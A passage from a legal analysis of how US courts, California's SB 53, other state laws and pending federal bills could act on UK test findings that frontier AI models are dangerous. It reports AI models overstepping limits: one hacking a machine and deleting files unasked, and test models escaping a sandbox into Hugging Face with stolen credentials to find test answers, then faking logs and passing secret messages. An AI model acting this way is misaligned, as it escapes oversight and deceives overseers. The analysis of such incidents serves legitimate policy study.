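A challenger might argue that *Loper Bright* also undermines *FedEx* and *Changji*, since both are older and compared *ultra vires* review with *Chevron*. The argument would probably fail, because the Supreme Court kept the strict *ultra vires* test in *NRC v. Texas*, a year after *Loper Bright*. *FedEx* and *Changji* also gave Commerce extra deference on national security, based on a separate line of cases, and it is less clear how much of that deference survives.

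The major questions doctrine could help a developer if an agency claimed a very large new power without clear authority from Congress. The Supreme Court considered the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down the President's emergency tariffs by six votes to three. The government had relied on its power to "regulate" importation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It had collected more than $200 billion by the time of the ruling, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

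Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and still applies when foreign affairs are involved, Reason (2026) reported. A developer challenging an export or sanctions order would quote both points. But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts on the doctrine. The other three justices in the majority joined a separate part of his opinion about the statute's text, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Roberts's statements about the doctrine therefore had three votes out of nine and don't bind lower courts. The doctrine looks "more tenuous" after the case, according to The Regulatory Review.

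Six justices supported the reasoning about text, which may be more useful to a developer. They wouldn't find a power to impose tariffs in a general word like "regulate". A court taking the same approach might not find a power over remote use of an American computer in the word "export". An order against sending weights abroad would be much less vulnerable to this argument, because such transfers are close to what Congress had in mind when it wrote ECRA.

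The major questions doctrine is a bigger threat to an agency that claims broad new power under an old consumer law. The FTC would be an obvious target for such a challenge if it claimed that its power over unfair practices let it approve every model before release. In an ECRA case, the doctrine may not help a challenger at all, because a lack of clear authorisation isn't the same as a clear prohibition.

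### Are models and weights speech?

The Hail Mary standard doesn't apply to constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a statute doesn't bar constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so, and section 4821 doesn't mention them. A developer's best constitutional argument probably rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Export controls on software have raised this issue before. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion without adequate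 time limits or court review. But the opinion isn't binding precedent, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), law professor Peter Junger wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also does things, and that the government can regulate what it does under a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and not to restrict much more speech than necessary.

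Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to share ideas with each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

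An essay in Lawfare, an online journal on national security law, argues the opposite, reasoning that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and model it. On that view, courts should apply strict scrutiny, which allows a restriction only if it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, because a tool doesn't become speech by being made from it. But researchers publish weights so others can study them, and a court might protect that exchange.

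The First Amendment argument about API access is more about a model's answers than its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that ChatGPT's answer isn't a message from one person to another, because it may name Paul as the best Beatle even if nobody at OpenAI agrees. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, replies that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He also compares a developer's choices about training and guardrails to editing, which the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. But in that case Justice Barrett wondered whether the protection weakens when a company leaves the choices to an AI system.

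The government doesn't need to win this whole debate to act on the deployed-model finding. Working attack code can break into a network whether or not anyone reads it, so an order to block that code targets what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. An order that shut down the whole model would be harder to defend, because it would also stop customers from getting help with letters, lessons and political arguments. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but the American company and its American customers do.

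### Stopping publication of the weights

The First Amendment problem is most serious for models with open weights, because the government would have to act before the weights are published. Lawyers call an order that blocks publication in advance a prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't overcome that presumption. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

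The government had more success at first in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews, but the government argued that the article could help another country build the bomb. Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction in March 1979, finding that publication could cause the kind of harm Stewart had described. The magazine appealed. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

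AISI's finding that a model would give real help with a biological weapon resembles the government's claim in *Progressive*. Published weights can't be recalled, which strengthens the argument that the harm would be irreparable. A model could be more dangerous than an article because it can answer follow-up questions and help the user fix mistakes. But the government would need evidence of how much more help the model gives than textbooks, search engines and other free models.

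Judge Warren could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly lets the government ask a court to stop people from disclosing nuclear weapons data. No statute gives the government the same power over model weights or information about biological weapons. Officials would have to rely on export control, whose exclusion for published material is uncertain. *Progressive* is also a single trial judge's ruling that no appeals court reviewed.

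An "is informed" letter also has some of the features that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. Officials can send one without going to a judge or setting a deadline for lifting it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship systems to have a short time limit and a prompt court decision, and it put the burden of proof on the government. Vagle (2026) thinks in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is good advice for the open-weights case too. If officials asked a judge for a short order while CAISI repeated AISI's test, they would have a much better chance of defending it than an open-ended letter.

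### Secret evidence from an ally

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and this protection also covers companies. A developer would normally expect to be told why the government is restricting its model and to have a chance to respond. This is difficult when the reason is a British report that the UK government wants to keep secret.

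The leading case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama, citing national security, ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had to give Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but didn't have to hand over classified evidence.

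In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's due process claim over the supply-chain designation. MeriTalk reported that the majority found the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic, given its reasons and let it contest the decision. In an emergency, an agency may therefore be able to restrict a company before hearing its reply, as long as it hears the reply soon afterwards.

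Due process would be a weaker argument against an export order. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so Commerce could argue that a ban on foreign access takes nothing the company owns. The company would reply that it also lost its American customers, because it couldn't separate them from foreigners by the deadline. This reply would be more convincing if Commerce knew, when it set the deadline, that the company couldn't separate them in time.

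In the three example cases, AISI has already told the developer what it found, so the company can probably answer the main point. Secrecy matters more if Britain adds intelligence, such as an intercepted message showing that a foreign hacking group is using the bypass. A judge can read classified evidence without showing it to the company. But Britain would then have to let an American judge see its material, and the company couldn't point out errors in it.

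Courts are more comfortable when public evidence is enough to decide a case. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and said that it hadn't relied on the government's classified evidence. That gives AISI another reason to keep its test results in an unclassified report. If the case needed live witnesses, an American court couldn't easily compel a British tester to appear. If CAISI repeated the test, its own staff could testify instead.

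### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company to delay a release, but they can't use threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, urged insurers to cut ties with the gun-rights group. According to the group, she also told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it cooperated.

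The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. It looked at what power Vullo had over the insurers, how she worded her message, whether she mentioned bad consequences, and how the insurers understood her. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten to use their legal powers to punish or suppress someone's speech.

If CAISI sent the developer in the open-weights case AISI's report and asked it to wait a week while staff repeated the test, that would be persuasion, provided the company could refuse without penalty. The same request from the Pentagon's Emil Michael would look more like coercion, because he has vowed to use export controls on companies that don't cooperate, and the company would understand the threat without his repeating it. The government would answer that he was worried about biological weapons, not anyone's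 opinions. If publishing weights isn't speech, *Vullo* might not apply.

An informal request is also difficult to challenge under the APA, which generally lets courts review only an agency's final action. A company can still sue over coercion and ask the court to order the release of officials' messages. The Cato Institute therefore goes too far when it argues that companies can't get a court to examine the executive's reasons because the executive doesn't have to publish them. But a company that sued would be challenging a government that can restrict its next model, and it might not win damages. After the Supreme Court's ruling, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

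Customers might have less to fear from suing, but they must prove that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people claimed that officials had pressured social media companies into removing their posts, but they lost because they couldn't show that the government caused the removals. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 in June would have had better evidence, because OpenAI publicly attributed the limits to the government's request. The customer would still have had to show that the request was a threat.

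## State reporting duties and state enforcement

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, whereas a state legislature has a general power to protect people's health and safety unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, used this power to pass the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since 1 January 2026, the Act has required developers of the largest models to report certain dangerous events to the state. A British test finding doesn't trigger that duty by itself, but it can matter under other parts of the Act.

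### What developers must report under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 reporting order used the same threshold, though California expressly counts the computing used to fine-tune or otherwise change the model later. Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

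The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
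- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Developers don't have to report catastrophic risks as such. They have to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
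- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The fourth kind doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

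A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office must review developers' reports, and from January 2027 it must send the governor and legislature an annual summary that doesn't identify anyone. The Act doesn't let the office order a developer to fix or withdraw a model.

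Legislators chose this narrow definition deliberately. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

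### Does a British finding trigger the duty?

In the deployed-model case, nobody has stolen the weights, and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The danger may not be a catastrophic risk under the Act, since the attack has human oversight when a person asks for the code and decides where to use it. If a customer used the code against a hospital and one patient died, the developer might not have to report it. The death wouldn't involve stolen weights or, on an ordinary reading, a loss of control of the model, and the harm would be far below the 50-person threshold.

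The finding about the unreleased model comes closer to qualifying. The model broke into a machine and deleted files without being asked, which is the sort of unsupervised conduct the Act describes. But nobody was hurt, and deleting some files does far less than $1 billion in damage. The only category left to consider is deception.

AISI gave the model a routine task, so the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply. The developer has a better argument, which is that the law covers only deception "against the frontier developer". If the model hid its actions from AISI's monitoring, it deceived a British institute and not the developer. The developer would also argue that one break-in doesn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of a catastrophe.

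AISI's warning could still lead to a report, for example if the company searched its own logs and found that the same model, while doing ordinary work for its engineers, had falsified records to get around monitoring. That could well be a critical safety incident, and the company would have 15 days from discovering it to report it.

The open-weights finding fits the definition of catastrophic risk best. If AISI has shown that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, more than 50 deaths are foreseeable. The developer might rely on an exclusion for information that people can already find in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". That wording rules out the defence Anthropic offered in June, that other models could do the same thing.

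Even so, the reporting duty doesn't arise, because a catastrophic risk becomes an incident only when harm results. The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. A developer that did have to report within 15 days could publish the weights first and still report on time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The state has already had to apply this definition to a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters off. The models found a flaw in the only service connecting their closed test environment to the outside, got onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

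An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that the Act isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The official was clearly right about three of the four categories, because there were no reports of injuries or of damage on the scale the Act requires. The deception category is harder to judge, because the Act excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED explained the result by saying that the Act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

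There was also some evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, METR found in its late-August report on the attack that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. An agent that falsifies the records its developer uses to monitor it seems to fit the Act's language quite well. Officials could still decide that the episode didn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But the official testified before METR published its report, and the office hasn't publicly explained how it applied this category to the faked logs.

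If such an attack on a real company doesn't count, a test result from London is very unlikely to. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the Act. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not cover the unreleased-model finding, because deleting someone's files doesn't necessarily expose anything confidential. The passage Engadget quotes also describes a duty to monitor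 for incidents, not a duty to report them.

The Act is only partly "designed to be updated", though Governor Gavin Newsom's office described it that way to Mission Local in response to criticism. The Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, though the legislature can change that at any time, as it can any other law.

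### Could AISI report the finding itself?

AISI can report a critical safety incident itself instead of relying on the developer, because SB 53 lets "a member of the public" do so. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to an online portal for confidential reports. The Act doesn't define a member of the public or require the person to live in California. A foreign government institute isn't the most natural example, but the Act doesn't exclude it, and a member of AISI's staff could submit the report if Cal OES objected.

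The form would be a bigger problem because it requires anyone reporting to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and AISI would struggle to do that honestly for any of the three findings. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public, so it could leave AISI's unread.

A report from AISI to California might not stay confidential. The Act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, but if the finding isn't such an incident, a journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. If that argument succeeded, the report could be disclosed unless another exemption applied. AISI's agreement with the developer might also restrict what it could send, as with a report to Washington.

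The Constitution shouldn't prevent the exchange. It bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, but accepting a report isn't an agreement. California went much further by making a carbon-trading agreement with Quebec, and in *United States v. California* (2020), a federal district court rejected the first Trump administration's challenge to it.

An employee of the developer may be able to do more with the finding than AISI can. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to California's Attorney General or "a federal authority". They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, but they don't have to wait for an incident. The company can't retaliate, and it can't make or enforce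 a contract that prevents the disclosure.

In the open-weights case, an engineer who had read AISI's report could therefore take it to CAISI or BIS before the publication date, even if the company disputed it. The protection is weaker in the deployed-model case because the danger may not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. It also doesn't cover contractors, who were included in an earlier version of the bill until legislators removed them.

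### What California can pass to Washington

The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but they don't have to. Before sending any, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. No federal agency has to act on the reports it receives, but a federal official could learn of a danger this way without using a subpoena.

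California also receives reports about models that nobody outside the company can use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The Act doesn't specify who must have carried out the assessment. If AISI's work on the unreleased model examined that risk, the summary should arguably include it. The developer would reply that AISI tested one model on one task and didn't assess how the company uses it.

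These summaries are probably the best chance of the unreleased-model finding reaching a government under SB 53, but it could take three months. The provision on sharing reports with the federal government doesn't mention them. The Act also requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, so a cautious state lawyer might refuse to forward a summary to Washington without the developer's consent.

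### How a finding can put a developer in breach

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the use of outside testers, security for unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The company largely decides what to promise, but if it promises to investigate credible outside evidence before releasing a model and then ignores AISI's report, it breaks California law even if no incident occurs.

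Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Publishing a model's weights counts as a release, but giving the model to AISI for testing doesn't. The company in the open-weights case would therefore have to publish this summary by the day it published the weights.

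SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had read AISI's report would risk violating this rule, as well as the FTC Act, if it announced that its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons. But a developer that honestly described the finding and explained why it disagreed could publish the model's weights the same day without breaching SB 53.

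### Fines, investigations and court orders

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the category, and much less for OpenAI or Anthropic. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section covers only large developers.

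The state may also have trouble detecting violations. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that officials have no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A report from AISI could help by giving the Attorney General something to compare with the company's published claims.

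SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a model. The Attorney General might be able to use California's older Unfair Competition Law, which lets him ask a court to halt an unlawful business practice. Courts can treat a violation of another statute as the unlawful practice, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. If a company had promised in its framework to hold back a model until it had dealt with a known biological risk, the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce that promise.

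Nobody has tested this argument. The company would say that legislators chose a fine as the penalty and deliberately left out a power over releases. SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and SB 53 requires neither. A judge might enforce a specific promise, but a framework that commits the company only to "consider" outside evidence gives a court very little to enforce.

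California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can investigate AI companies without a frontier-AI law. In January 2026 his office wrote to xAI, telling it to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of people without their consent. By February he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Mission Local reports that he has also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, though the state had decided OpenAI didn't have to report it.

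Other states have acted without any law like SB 53. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Both attorneys general are Republicans, so interest in enforcement isn't confined to Democratic states.

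A state could use a subpoena to get AISI's report from the developer, much as the FTC could demand it. For the deployed-model finding, consumer-protection law may be more useful to a state than SB 53. State attorneys general can generally ask a court to stop deceptive sales practices without showing that the danger could kill 50 people. They would still need evidence that the company had misled its customers or treated them unfairly.

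### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The 72-hour deadline doesn't apply if the developer decides that a British test result isn't an incident.

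The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have fit AISI's findings better. It counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a safety incident if the behavior gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The unreleased-model finding might well have qualified. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have covered the open-weights case.

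Hochul and legislators agreed to amendments that brought the bill much closer to SB 53 and removed its prohibition on release. Under the amended Act, a finding alone probably won't trigger a report, for the same reasons as in California. New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may make it more likely that someone reads a warning from abroad, but the office can't block a release under the Act.

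Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, provides a way to check compliance. It is the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor who knew about AISI's finding could ask the developer how it had responded and would expect to see records, which makes it harder for a company to ignore a British report. But an audit looks at how the company manages risk over a period, so it is a slow response to a model that is already on sale or due out next week. SB 315 isn't a licensing law, and an auditor who finds a failure can't take a model off the market.

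California added two audit laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework under which auditors "can assess" models, not a requirement that every frontier developer hire one, although its headline suggests that audits are now compulsory.

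As the article describes them, neither law gives a foreign government's test any special status. AISI could perhaps apply to join the register, but it would have little reason to, because it tests what models can do and doesn't certify that companies obey Californian law. Its findings are more likely to be used as evidence by a registered auditor, who could compare them with the developer's own results and tell the state if the company had overlooked AISI's. Stopping the model would still require some other legal power.

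### The federal effort to displace state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national policy in place of these state laws. In December 2025 the President signed an executive order, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026. That law concerns unfair decisions about people, such as job applicants, so the case doesn't directly test a duty to report dangerous models.

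An executive order can't cancel a state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict or when Congress intends to take over a subject. A President's policy preference isn't enough to override state law. Executive Order 14409 doesn't create a mandatory federal system that California's SB 53 could obstruct. A company can report an incident to California and also volunteer its model for federal review.

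The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by making developers publish their views on risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. That requirement forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. Requiring developers to publish a framework might raise a similar First Amendment problem, but requiring them to report confidentially that a model has injured someone would be much easier to defend, because such a report is mostly a statement of fact.

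The administration could also argue that California is interfering with foreign policy, particularly if the state acted on a British warning that the federal government had chosen to ignore. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it conflicted with the President's agreements with European governments on how to settle claims on those policies. SB 53 is easier to defend because it regulates current risks from companies doing business in California, and no known agreement with Britain assigns those risks to the federal government alone.

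Another argument is that one state shouldn't regulate a national market. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. A reporting rule also costs a large AI company far less than rebuilding barns costs a farmer.

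SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, which a developer can then choose to follow instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates SB 53. California could therefore make federal guidance binding on a company that opted into it, even though the guidance is voluntary under federal law.

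Congress could displace all of these laws with a single statute, but as of December 2026 it hasn't. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Meanwhile, the administration can keep suing individual states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI, but it also reports signs of a consensus among the states, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

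### Newsom's panel and Anthropic's letter

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A governor's order, like a President's, generally cannot authorize an agency to impose rules on private companies without a statute. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to designate equivalent federal standards. Rules on when a company may release a model would almost certainly need a new law.

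That month Newsom also convened a panel of AI experts to propose safety requirements. Anthropic wrote to him on 15 October with its recommendations, and CNA reported the letter on 28 October. The company argued that officials should be able to ask a judge to block the release of a model if a review found it seriously dangerous. It opposed requiring developers to build a "kill switch" that could shut down a whole model, and preferred narrower measures, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer.

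After the June export order, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. Its proposal would give the state more power than it has now, but officials would have to prove their case to someone outside the government. A quick court decision would also answer some of the First Amendment objections to a secret or open-ended ban. But the reported parts of the letter leave important questions open, including who carries out the review, how strong the evidence must be, and whether a court could act while the developer was still disputing the result.

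If the review could draw on AISI's work, the proposal would help most in the open-weights case. California's lawyers could take the British evidence to a judge during the week before publication and ask for a short delay, but they would need a statute that let the judge act before anyone had been hurt. The narrower measures Anthropic prefers wouldn't work once the weights were public.

Those measures suit the deployed-model case much better. If AISI could identify the accounts or the kind of request involved, the developer could block them without affecting other users. A bypass that any customer could use would need a broader fix. In the unreleased-model case, stopping one agent would help only if the company knew which agent was misbehaving and no others were doing the same.

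Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with the panel's work. Until they change the law, California can fine a large developer for concealing an incident or breaking its published promises, but it has no clear power to block a model's release based on an AISI finding that the model is dangerous.

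## Bills that would let the government stop a model

Congress could give a federal agency the power to stop a model, which California lacks. Several proposals from 2026 would do so, but none had become law by December. The proposals differ on whether officials could step in before every release, when a catastrophe looks imminent, or only after something has gone wrong outside a test. This largely determines whether a British test finding could lead to an order.

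### The main proposals

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, contains the most detailed emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, a threshold close to SB 53's. It is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

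The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there isn't time. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. To keep the model suspended for longer, the Secretary must set out the facts and reasons in a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

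Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day. The bill would require large developers to build the ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a developer to use that ability once a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage also counts. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $20 million a day.

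The American AI Security Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the government real authority over a model before its release. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it and again after substantially modifying it. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, much as a drug maker could under the 1938 drug law.

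Anthropic has drafted its own bill and is lobbying for it. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that poses an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

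The same article names Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as drafters of a Senate bill on catastrophic risks. The bill appears to be the bipartisan proposal that CNA described in October, which would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court.

The rows below on the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are based on the bills' texts. The other rows are based on press accounts, which leave several points unclear.

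| Proposal | Who decides | Standard of proof | Courts | Internal use | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | None stated; the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | Company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Doubtful, because the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others | No clause overriding them, apart from public-records laws |
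| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at the hearing | Federal district court in Washington, generally only after a final order | Yes | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| American AI Security Act | NSA reviews, under Commerce regulations | Not reported | Not reported | Apparently not, because the review precedes release | Not reported |
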